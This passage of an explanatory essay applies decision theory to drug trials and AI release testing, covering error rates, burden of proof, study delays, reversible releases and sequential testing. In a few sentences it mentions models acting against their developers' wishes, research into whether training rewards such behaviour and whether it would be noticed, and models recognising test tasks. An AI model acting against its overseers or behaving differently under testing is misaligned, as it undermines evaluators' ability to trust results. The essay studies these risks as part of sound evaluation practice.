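For pancreatic cancer, the best false-positive rate was 27.9%, in a trial with about 1,000 patients in each group. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2%, with about 2,400 in each group. The best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. The conventional design, with a 2.5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, would be the best choice only for a disease milder than any on the list and rarer than all but one of them. In a later version under the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2%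 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best false-positive rate would be 51.2%. Most of that increase occurs because the calculation also chooses a smaller, faster trial. With the trial size held fixed, the rate would rise only to about 33%.

The calculation's estimate of the cost of rejecting a good drug is a bigger weakness. It counts the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured patients, yet the drug it models improves the measured outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If such a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formulas would put the best rate between 3% and 4%, close to the convention.

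Another way to weigh the two errors is to ask patients. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best false-positive rate was 3.2%. For patients who were more averse to risk, or for a riskier device, it could be below 2.5%. The team, which included FDA staff and employees of device makers, noted that regulators also weigh evidence besides statistical significance. The FDA is also less rigid than the model because it often approves drugs whose testing fell short of its own guidance, according to a JAMA study cited by UCLA Anderson Review.

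Another objection is that the false-positive rate also affects which drugs companies bring to trial. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does. A company with a useless drug can pass the trial by luck. If the trial costs 15 and approval is worth 100, running the trial is profitable on average whenever the chance of passing is above 15%. The regulator can deter such companies by setting the false-positive rate at the cost of the trial divided by the company's gain from approval. Tetenov estimates this ratio at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial.

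At the 27.9% recommended for pancreatic cancer, companies might therefore test more useless drugs, and the 50% prior would no longer hold. But Tetenov's figure is six times the conventional 2.5%, so concern about incentives does not by itself justify 2.5%. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) extends this line of work to companies' choice of trial size.

A lenient standard can lead to the approval of a drug that later fails a larger trial, as happened with Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. The FDA approved it in 2022 based on a trial with 137 patients, after its advisory committee first voted against approval and then reversed itself. A second trial, with 664 patients, found no benefit (McCaffrey, *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS*). The maker announced in April 2024 that it would withdraw the drug (Medical Xpress, *US company withdraws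 ALS drug after it fails in trial*, 2024).

The ALS Association (2024), the main American patients' group, stood by its support for early approval. It argued that if the drug had worked, waiting for the second trial would have denied patients a life-extending treatment for two years. Since the drug did not work, it said, the worst outcome was that patients took something ineffective without risk of harm.

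The drug's failure does not prove the approval wrong, because the decision has to be judged on what the FDA knew in 2022. But the association's argument goes too far. If approving a useless drug cost nothing, the action threshold would allow approval of any drug with the slightest chance of working, and no trial would be necessary. Approval did have costs, including a list price of $158,000 a year. The second trial was also already under way, which was an unusual safeguard. Brennan (2019) reports in *Is FDA Too Lax With its Drug Approval Standards?* that critics have complained that the studies the FDA requires after approval are often inadequate or never done, although senior FDA officials disputed the wider charge that its standards had become too low.

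Regulators also feel some harms more than others. According to a commentary from FEE, a free-market organization, the FDA errs toward caution because people can identify the victims of a bad drug, but nobody can name the patients who died for lack of a good one. Whoever sets the pass mark has to count both groups.

### Who has to prove their case

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data give strong evidence against it. In drug approval the null hypothesis is that the drug does not work, so the company has to prove that it does. In the release example, the null hypothesis under the 5% convention was instead that the model is harmless, so anyone who thought it was dangerous had to prove it.

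The company could have started from the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous and released it only if a dangerous model would score that low at most 5% of the time, which would put the cut-off at 0.36. The two rules disagree about models that score between 0.36 and 1.64, a range that includes 31% of harmless models and 31% of dangerous ones. Requiring proof of safety gives an expected loss of 3.9, almost as low as the loss at the best cut-off, while requiring proof of danger gives 7.6.

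A different prior or different costs can reverse this result. At a prior of 1%, requiring proof of danger has an expected loss of 0.9, while requiring proof of safety has an expected loss of 3.6, because it holds back more than a third of the harmless models to catch very few dangerous ones. Releasing every model untested has an expected loss of 1.0. A burden of proof is a crude way of taking the prior and the costs into account, and it works reasonably well when it falls on the side whose mistake has the higher expected loss.

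The choice between requiring proof of danger and requiring proof of safety matters most when the evidence is weak. With no testing, the company could release every model under the first rule and none under the second. Suppose it tests a quarter as much, so that the averages for dangerous and harmless models are only one standard deviation apart. If the rule requires proof of danger at the 5% level, the test misses 74% of dangerous models. A developer that wants to release then has a reason to test badly, because a poor test is less likely to prove danger. If the rule requires proof of safety at the same level, the test holds back 74% of harmless models, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better one.

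Tetenov's argument about incentives also favors putting the burden on the party that gains from approval. The lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) extend the argument to researchers, who collect costly data to win acceptance for theories they will benefit from. Testing a model costs a developer little compared with the income from a successful release, so by his rule a dangerous model's chance of passing would have to be very low. But the rule works by discouraging people who know their product is bad, and a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. Some AI companies have taken on part of the burden by adding safeguards when they could not rule out a danger.

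Another option is to put the burden of proof on neither side. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1945 that when a choice between two options is due, it makes more sense to pick the one the evidence favors, even by a small margin. Another paper by Tetenov describes this as in effect a test with a 50% false-positive rate. In the release example, the evidence favors danger above a score of 1, where the two bell curves cross. That cut-off has a loss of 4.4, which is far lower than the loss under the 5% convention but higher than the loss at the best cut-off, because it doesn't depend on the prior or the difference in costs.

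### Whether scientists should set the pass mark at all

The cut-off of 0.54 depends on the judgment that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists should make such judgments. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they cannot avoid it. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, and no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk.

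Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals. Rudner had anticipated the reply, and argued that reporting a probability already involves accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey did not think that holding a degree of belief involved accepting anything.

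Medicine has a similar disagreement. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* contrasts the traditional view that the goal of a trial is to learn about a treatment with the view that designing a trial is a decision problem.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas applied the argument to the uncertain choices scientists make long before they have a hypothesis to accept. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Counting the borderline slides as tumors makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as healthy. Scientists who report only a probability have still made choices like this one.

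Both positions can be tried on a safety result with several audiences. Suppose the company's model scores 0.8. With a prior of 20%, its probability of being dangerous is now 14%. Three groups want to use the result:

- Managers deciding on a general release have an action threshold of 9%, so they should hold the model.
- A sales team wants to offer it to a few vetted customers. A miss there would cost 20 and a false alarm 5, so the threshold is 20%, and the team should go ahead.
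- A partner wants the company to publish the model's weights, which nobody could take back. A miss would cost 400 and a false alarm 10, so the threshold is about 2%, and the company should refuse.

If the company's scientists apply the 5% convention and report finding no significant sign of danger, they are correct by their own standard, but two of the three groups may make the wrong choice. No single verdict would suit all three groups, so Jeffrey is right on this point, and reporting the 14% serves everyone better.

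But the 14% depends on the scientists' prior. An outside official who started at 40% should end at 31% after seeing the same score. The scientists can solve this by also reporting the likelihood ratio. Here, a score of 0.8 is about two thirds as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. Readers can then combine this ratio with their own priors.

Douglas's objection is harder to answer. Suppose the model completed some of the test attacks only after a tester gave it a hint. Counting those attempts as failures gives the score of 0.8. Counting them as successes gives 1.2, which would raise the probability of danger from 14% to 27%, and the sales team should no longer go ahead. The scientists had to decide how to grade the hinted attempts before they had any probability to report. They can publish both figures, but a test involves dozens of such choices, too many to report every combination.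 They can reasonably report only the choices that would move the probability across some audience's threshold, but to do that they need to know the thresholds. Jeffrey's division of labor therefore works only if the scientists know something about the decisions.

Reporting probabilities can also hide how often a procedure goes wrong. *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses in a Bayesian adaptive trial design* suggests that researchers could stop controlling false-positive rates altogether and base decisions on the probability that a treatment works. *Statistical significance and its critics* objects that the error rate would still be high, but readers could not tell this from the reported probability. A developer could exploit this by testing a model repeatedly. With the cut-off at 0.54, a dangerous model passes 7% of the time. If its developer tests it five times and the errors are independent,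 it has a 31% chance of passing at least once. The reported probability would correct for this only if it were calculated from all five results, rather than from a single pass. Readers therefore need to know how many times the developer ran the test, along with the probability.

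## Counting the time an answer takes to arrive

In the release example, both tests gave their results before the managers had to choose, which made the rigorous test worth 6.6 and the quick test 2.4. In practice, a rigorous study might take most of a year, and the managers have to do something with the model in the meantime. Any losses during the wait reduce the value of the answer.

### When losses build up month by month

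Suppose the company will replace the model after 12 months and the losses build up evenly over that time. A dangerous model that causes losses of 100 over the full year then causes losses of about 8 for each month it is on sale. The managers can change their choice at any time at no extra cost. The quick test takes a few days, so its result is available almost from the start.

Until the rigorous result arrives, managers with no other evidence hold the model back, as they would without a study. If the result arrives in month m, it can reduce their losses only over the remaining 12 − m months:

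value of the rigorous test = 6.6 × (12 − m) / 12

Each month of waiting takes 0.55 off the value of the rigorous test's answer. The answer is worth 3.3 after six months and 2.4, the same as the quick test, after about 7.6 months. If the rigorous answer would arrive later than that, a company that can run only one test should choose the quick one, even though the rigorous one makes far fewer mistakes.

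A company can usually run both tests. If the rigorous result arrives at the end of month 8, the quick test alone is worth 2.4, the rigorous test alone 2.2, and the two in sequence 3.8. With both, the managers follow the quick result for the first eight months, which is worth 1.6, and the rigorous result for the last four, which is worth 2.2. The quick test added nothing to the rigorous one when both results arrived together, but here the values add up because the managers use the results in different months.

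The quick result also makes the rigorous test harder to justify, since adding that test raises the total by only 1.4, from 2.4 to 3.8. A rigorous test that cost 2 would break even if it were the only test available, but it would not be worth its cost to a company that already had the quick result.

The value of the rigorous test also depends on what the quick test found. If the quick test cleared the model, the company has released it with a 5.9% chance that it is dangerous, and finishing the rigorous test is worth 1.7 over the last four months. If the quick test flagged the model, finishing the rigorous test is worth only about 0.8, because it can at most end a needless delay. The rigorous test is therefore worth more for models that passed the quick test, though it is tempting to move on from those and examine the ones that failed.

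The assumption that losses build up evenly is a guess. If the monthly loss started at zero and rose steadily as more customers adopted the model, more of the harm would come late, and the rigorous test would remain better than the quick one until about month 9.6. If most of the harm came in the first weeks, a late answer would be worth much less. It would also be worth less if the company had published the model's weights and could no longer withdraw it.

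### When nobody knows the deadline

Some choices come only once, at a date nobody can predict. Suppose the managers will have to make one final choice about the model when a rival launches something similar. They think there is an even chance of this happening within six months. If it hasn't happened by then, they think there is an even chance of it happening in the six months after that, and so on. The probability that the choice is still open in month m is 2^(−m/6), so

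value of the rigorous test = 6.6 × 2^(−m/6)

This value falls to 2.4 after about 8.8 months. The table shows the value of the rigorous test alone and with the quick test as a stopgap. The quick test alone is worth 2.4 throughout.

| Month the rigorous result arrives | Steady losses: rigorous test alone | Steady losses: both tests | One choice, unknown date: rigorous test alone | One choice, unknown date: both tests |
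|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

If the managers knew that the choice would come at the end of month 6, a rigorous result in month 4 would be worth the full 6.6 and one in month 8 would be worth nothing. Not knowing the date lowers the value of a study that would have been on time and gives some value to one that would have been late.

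The break-even point is always about one and a half times the period within which the choice has an even chance of being made. If that period is three months, the rigorous test has to arrive within about 4.4 months to beat the quick one, and if it is a year, within about 17.5 months. An error in estimating the period therefore shifts the break-even point in proportion. The formula assumes that, while the choice is open, the chance of it being made in the next month stays the same. That assumption suits a rival's launch better than a vote that must take place before a legislature's session ends.

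Knowing the decision date in advance can be valuable. Suppose the company can run only one test, and the rigorous one, which takes eight months, is worth 2.6, slightly more than the quick one. If the managers knew the date, they would choose the rigorous test when the decision was more than eight months away, which has a 40% chance, and the quick test otherwise. The average value would then be 4.1, so knowing the date is worth about 1.4. But running both tests is also worth 4.1, even without knowing the date, so a cheap quick test can make up for not knowing it.

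A funder of AI safety research has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its deadline is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The funder should spend quickly if AGI is close, and save and build up its capacity if AGI is far off. A 2022 model of this choice compares two beliefs about when AGI will arrive, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. It scores each spending plan by the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for time.

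In the model, a funder that switches from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and changes its plan to match, raises its score by about 40%. Switching the other way raises it by about 20%, so wrongly expecting the later date is the worse mistake. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date gains very little, because the best plan hardly changes. Both large gains assume that the new belief is correct, and the modeler guessed the inputs, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the percentages. The pattern suggests that research on timelines is worth most to people who are very sure of a date and could be persuaded that they are wrong.

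### The patients treated while a trial runs

Health economists used to calculate the value of a trial by multiplying its value per patient by the number of future patients, excluding those who took part. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008), by Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan, points out that this method treats the result as if it were available on the day the trial begins. But doctors go on treating patients outside the trial while researchers recruit participants, follow them up and analyze the data, and those patients cannot benefit from the result either.

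Suppose 1,000 people a year develop a disease, a trial can recruit 250 people a year, and its results would be useful until 10 years from the start of the trial. Follow-up and analysis take another two years after recruitment. With 500 participants, the trial reports after four years. The old formula counts 9,500 patients who could benefit, but only 6,000 remain by then. With 1,000 participants, it reports after six years, and only 4,000 remain. Under the old formula, doubling the trial reduces the number who could benefit by 500, so a gain of about 6% in value per patient would justify it. The corrected count falls by 2,000, so the value per patient would have to rise by half.

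Follow-up and analysis take the same time whatever the size of the trial, so that delay lowers the value of every design equally. Recruitment takes longer when a trial needs more participants, so it lowers the value of large trials more. Eckermann and Willan conclude that allowing for time makes a trial less likely to be worth running, and makes the best trial smaller when one is worth running. The loss is greater if a health service withholds a promising treatment until the result comes in, much as the company in the example holds back a model that is probably harmless.

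In AI testing, this argument for smaller studies applies mainly to research with human participants. A team can run thousands of automated attempts in parallel, so a larger sample doesn't have to take longer. But the team still has to build the test and interpret the results, and the time this takes reduces the value of an automated study too.

### A trial that took more than a year

The best-documented example in AI safety is a trial of whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory biology. By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Such tests could help developers rule out danger only while their models did worse than experts. Once every new model outscored the experts, the results were predictable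 and could no longer change a decision.

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, studied the question in the laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

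The participants worked on their own for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The organizers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

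The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance easily explains that difference. After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI access made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly range from modestly reducing the success rate to more than doubling it.

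The interval is wide because the organizers planned the trial for many more successes, at rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. When only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result of the comparison, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on its main question. The trial was long and careful, and testing real people in a real laboratory made it far more valid than a written test, but its random error was still large.

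Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time in the laboratory. Either would make the answer more precise but delay it. Measuring outcomes that more people reach would add less delay. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the organizers tracked. Such measures can detect a difference with fewer people, but a person can complete most of the steps and still fail to make a virus.

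The eight weeks in the laboratory were a small part of the work. According to METR, whose account comes from someone who helped run the trial, the whole project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit the participants. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first session and six months after the last. Because well-known written biology tests cost a similar amount, at an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, METR's writer sees a shortage of capable staff as the main obstacle to further trials. Repeating the trial should be faster now that the tasks exist.

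Four frontier models came out while the trial ran. The participants with AI could use GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The result therefore comes from a changing mixture of models, most of them older than those the public was using by the end.

### What the trial changed

The models in the trial had been on sale for months when the paper came out, so it could no longer inform their release, but it did change what experts believed. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before they saw the results: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of trial participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists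 were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

The institute had also asked about the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so the trial may not explain all of the narrowing.

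A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% matters for a decision only if the action threshold lies between the two, and nobody has named a decision for which it does. But the trial's value before it began included the other results it might have found, so it would be unfair to judge it by this one alone. Parry and colleagues asked what different results from a future trial would imply. The median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and only 5% without, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded at the core tasks. Estimates that far apart would be more likely to lead to different decisions about safeguards.

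The trial also narrowed a disagreement about what beginners can do without AI, and METR counts this among the trial's main benefits. Without it, experts could have disputed whether a 20% success rate in a later trial meant that AI was helping or only that the tasks were easy. The measured baseline of 6.6% leaves much less room for that dispute, although the baseline is somewhat uncertain because it rests on five successes out of 76.

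### When a new model replaces the one in the study

The baseline should stay valid longer than the rest of the result, because people's performance without AI changes slowly. The finding about AI applies to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution that it may not be a good estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and note that later systems specialized in biology make fewer mistakes on some of the same tasks.

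The release example shows how quickly a reassuring result can lose its value. Suppose the rigorous test clears the company's model, leaving a 1.3% chance that it is dangerous, and the company then trains a more capable successor. If the old model was dangerous, the new one is too. If the old model was harmless, there is still some chance that the new one is dangerous. Once that chance exceeds about 8%, the successor's overall probability of being dangerous passes the 9% threshold, and the managers should hold it back until they have tested it.

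A warning goes out of date more slowly than a clear result. If the rigorous test flagged the old model, the successor has at least an 83% chance of being dangerous, however much more capable it is, unless the company has added safeguards. But at a prior of 20% the managers would hold the model anyway, so only a clear result is useful to them, and it goes out of date sooner. Similarly, the Active Site trial's finding of little benefit from 2025 models is weak evidence about 2027 models, whereas a large benefit would have remained a reason for concern.

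How far a clear result applies to later years is a matter of judgment. After learning the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasters evidently thought the finding would hold up well. Parry and colleagues also note that AI has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on written tests, so the forecasters' confidence deserves some caution.

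Frequent replacement also shortens the time in which a slow study can be useful. If the same losses are spread evenly over a shorter life, the rigorous test beats the quick one only if it arrives in the first 64% of that life. That is 7.6 months for a model with a 12-month life and less than two months for one with a three-month life. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later, on November 9. Customers often keep using an older model after a new one comes out, so a finding usually stays useful for longer than the gap between releases, but probably not long enough for a study that takes more than a year from planning to publication.

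### How long developers allow for testing

METR puts the usual time between the end of training and the planned release at days or a few weeks. OpenAI's o3 had only days of testing, according to the Financial Times. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release on August 7, 2025, according to its report on the model. If someone had started a trial like Active Site's on the day METR got access, with every participant already recruited, GPT-5 would have been released halfway through the laboratory sessions.

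Governments and developers have since put more of these periods in writing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, set up voluntary early government access to the most capable models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order creates no licensing requirement, so a developer can decline to take part.

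On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, as Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait. The main purpose is to slow the rate at which AI speeds up its own development, so 14 days isn't Anthropic's estimate of how long a good test takes. It is long enough for something like the quick test. An eight-week trial would fit into 60 to 90 days only if the tasks and participants were ready in advance, and it would leave 4 to 34 days for the analysis.

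One proposal does allow enough time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that annawang quotes, has suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should be able to assist AI research. Active Site's trial took about eight months from its first session to publication, so it would have fitted within that period.

Longer waits have set developers back in the past. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. This is the developer's own estimate, and developers have an interest in showing that caution puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic also says it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify when it had planned to begin.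 Outsiders need both the planned and actual dates to know whether a company has allowed extra time.

Developers can also gain time by testing a model before its training is over. In the dispute about o3, The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test intermediate versions instead of the released model, while OpenAI said the two were almost identical. Whether early testing is worthwhile depends on how much the model changes afterward. Results on a nearly identical version that arrive before the release can be more useful than results on the final version that arrive after it, but late training can add abilities that the earlier version lacked.

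Another way is to give outside evaluators continuous access. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, with some exceptions such as customer data and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to what they publish, but cannot veto their findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that a team of six from the evaluator Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, but complains that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

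Four months is longer than almost any testing period before a release. Apollo's researchers can spend that long partly because much of their work concerns how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. They will examine, for example, whether training rewards a model for working against its developers, and whether the company would notice if it did. If OpenAI trains its next model in much the same way, what they learn will still be useful after that model replaces the current one.

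## Deciding whether to wait for a better answer

Developers set many of their own deadlines, such as release dates, and can move them, so they can decide whether to take more time as well as which study fits the time they have. Once they have a first result, they can act on it, with or without further study, or hold the model back and keep studying.

Eckermann and Willan, who adjusted the value of a trial to account for the patients treated while it runs, compared the same three options for health services in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007). HTA, or health technology assessment, is the process of deciding which treatments to pay for. When a new treatment looks better than the old one but may not be, the service can adopt it without more research, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adopting it and run a trial. The best option depends on the cost of reversal,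 which is what the service loses by abandoning a treatment it has adopted, and the cost of delay, which is the benefit patients miss while the service waits.

If the adoption is irreversible, a later trial cannot change it, so the service must choose between adopting now and delaying for the trial. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) shows that delay is then better if the trial's EVSI exceeds its full cost, including the benefit patients miss during the delay. If the service can reverse the adoption, it may do best to adopt the treatment while running the trial. But a high cost of reversal makes that trial less valuable, because fewer bad results justify a reversal and each reversal gains less.

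### The release example after a clear result

Suppose the quick test has cleared the company's model and the rigorous result is due in three months. Of 1,000 models like this one, the quick test clears 680, of which 40 are dangerous. The losses below are averaged over all 1,000 models, to match the earlier totals, and exclude the price of the rigorous test.

If the company releases the cleared models and stops testing, the 40 dangerous ones add 4.0 to the expected loss. If it releases them, finishes the rigorous test and can withdraw a model freely, those 40 are on sale for only a quarter of the year, which adds 1.0. For the other nine months the managers follow the rigorous result. Its two misses and 32 false alarms add 0.4, for a total of 1.4. If the company instead holds the models for three months, it loses a quarter of a year's benefit from 640 harmless ones, or 1.6, and the same 0.4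 brings the total to 2.0.

| Choice after a clear quick test | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Release and stop testing | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Release and finish the rigorous test | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Hold until the rigorous result | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The managers should therefore release now if they can undo it and wait if they cannot. If they can undo a release, their choice for the next three months has no effect on later choices, so they can do whatever looks best now. That is to release, because the probability of danger is 5.9%, below the action threshold of 9%. If a release is final, releasing now also means they can't use the rigorous result. Waiting for that result is better than releasing now as long as it arrives within about 7.1 months.

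These figures depend on four assumptions: losses build up evenly over 12 months, the two tests make mistakes independently, a dangerous model does no harm while the company holds it back, and the managers will act on a bad result. If the managers would keep selling a flagged model, the release is final in practice, and they should compare 4.0 with 2.0.

Most real releases can be reversed, but at some cost in broken contracts and angry customers. The rigorous test flags 70 of the 680 cleared models, so each unit of withdrawal cost adds 0.07 to the loss from releasing now. Waiting becomes the better choice once a withdrawal costs more than about 8.6, which is nearly as much as keeping a harmless model off the market for the whole year. If a withdrawal cost more than about 37, the managers would do better to leave even a flagged model on sale, so the test would have no value after a release.

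### Hosted models and published weights

Releasing a model that runs on the developer's own servers is nearly reversible, so a clear result from a quick test can justify the release if the rigorous test continues and someone has the authority to withdraw the model.

Published weights are close to the irreversible case, and the example probably understates the difference. Copies stay in circulation after the company has moved on to another model, so the loss from a miss could be much greater than 100. If the loss is 400, the figure used earlier for publication, the action threshold is about 2%, and a model that has passed only the quick test is above it. The company can publish only if it finishes the study and the model also passes the rigorous test, which lowers its probability of danger to 0.3%.

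A company can also make a release more reversible by limiting it at first. The release to vetted customers from the earlier section risks a fifth of the harm of a general release and brings half the benefit. If the company sells the model only to those customers until the rigorous result arrives, the total loss is 1.4, compared with 2.0 for holding it back completely. A developer that wants to publish weights could host the model for a small group first.

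Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos in April 2026, limiting access to approved security partners through a program called Project Glasswing. In the first month, Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI before it ships*. The partners benefited immediately, and their results also provided evidence about the danger, since a model that finds flaws for a defender could find them for an attacker.

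For AI, the weakest assumption is that an unreleased model does no harm. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against treating unreleased systems as completely safe. A developer's own staff can misuse a model, the model may act against their wishes, and a thief can steal its weights from storage. Developers also use new models heavily before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Delaying a public release while staff use the model freely leaves some of the risk in place. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore warns against delaying the release unless development and internal use wait as well.

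### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

So far the managers have chosen between studies of a fixed size. They could also look at the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed this method, called sequential testing, in the 1940s. After each observation, the researcher updates the probability of danger. The managers hold the model if that probability is high enough and release it if the probability is low enough. In between, they keep testing because the next observation is worth the time and resources it takes.

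Suppose the company can repeat the quick test with fresh tasks each time, that each round costs 0.3 in staff time and delay, and that the errors in different rounds are independent. Each result moves the odds of danger by a factor of 4, as before, so from 20% the probability can rise to 50%, 80% and 94%, or fall to 5.9%, 1.5% and 0.4%. Working backward from the last round gives the best rule:

| Rounds left before the choice is due | Keep testing if the probability of danger is |
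|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5%, 5.9%, 20%, 50% or 80% |
| 2 or 3 | 1.5%, 5.9%, 20% or 50% |
| 1 | 5.9% or 20% |

The boundaries narrow as the deadline approaches because fewer results remain that could change the choice, so evidence too weak to settle the matter a month before can be enough on the last day. With one round left, a clear result would lower a model at 50% only to 20%. The managers would still hold it at 20%, so they should hold it now and save the cost of the round. With two rounds left, two clear results would lower it to 5.9% and allow a release.

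With up to four rounds, this rule gives an expected loss of 2.9, including the cost of testing, compared with 3.2 for always running all four. This modest gain disappears if the rounds share a flaw, such as tasks that the model recognizes as a test.

Retesting until the model passes is not Wald's method, because it has no boundary at which the developer would hold the model.

Thijssen and Bregantini (2017), in *Costly Sequential Experimentation and Project Valuation*, extend the method to decisions about investing in a new technology and illustrate it with a trial of robot-assisted prostate surgery. They call the range between the boundaries the "inaction region". More noise in the observations narrows this region, because each observation provides less information at the same cost, whereas in standard investment models, where the payoff itself is uncertain, more uncertainty is a reason to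 wait longer. The region also shrinks when results take longer to arrive, and with a long enough delay the best rule can be to decide immediately, whatever the prior.

Their finding about delay applies to dangers that appear only over long tasks or among many interacting agents. Test results for these dangers arrive late, so they may not be worth waiting for even when the danger is serious. The managers would then have to decide based on what they already believe, which usually means holding back a release that is irreversible and could cause a large loss.

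### What the pauses of 2026 were waiting for

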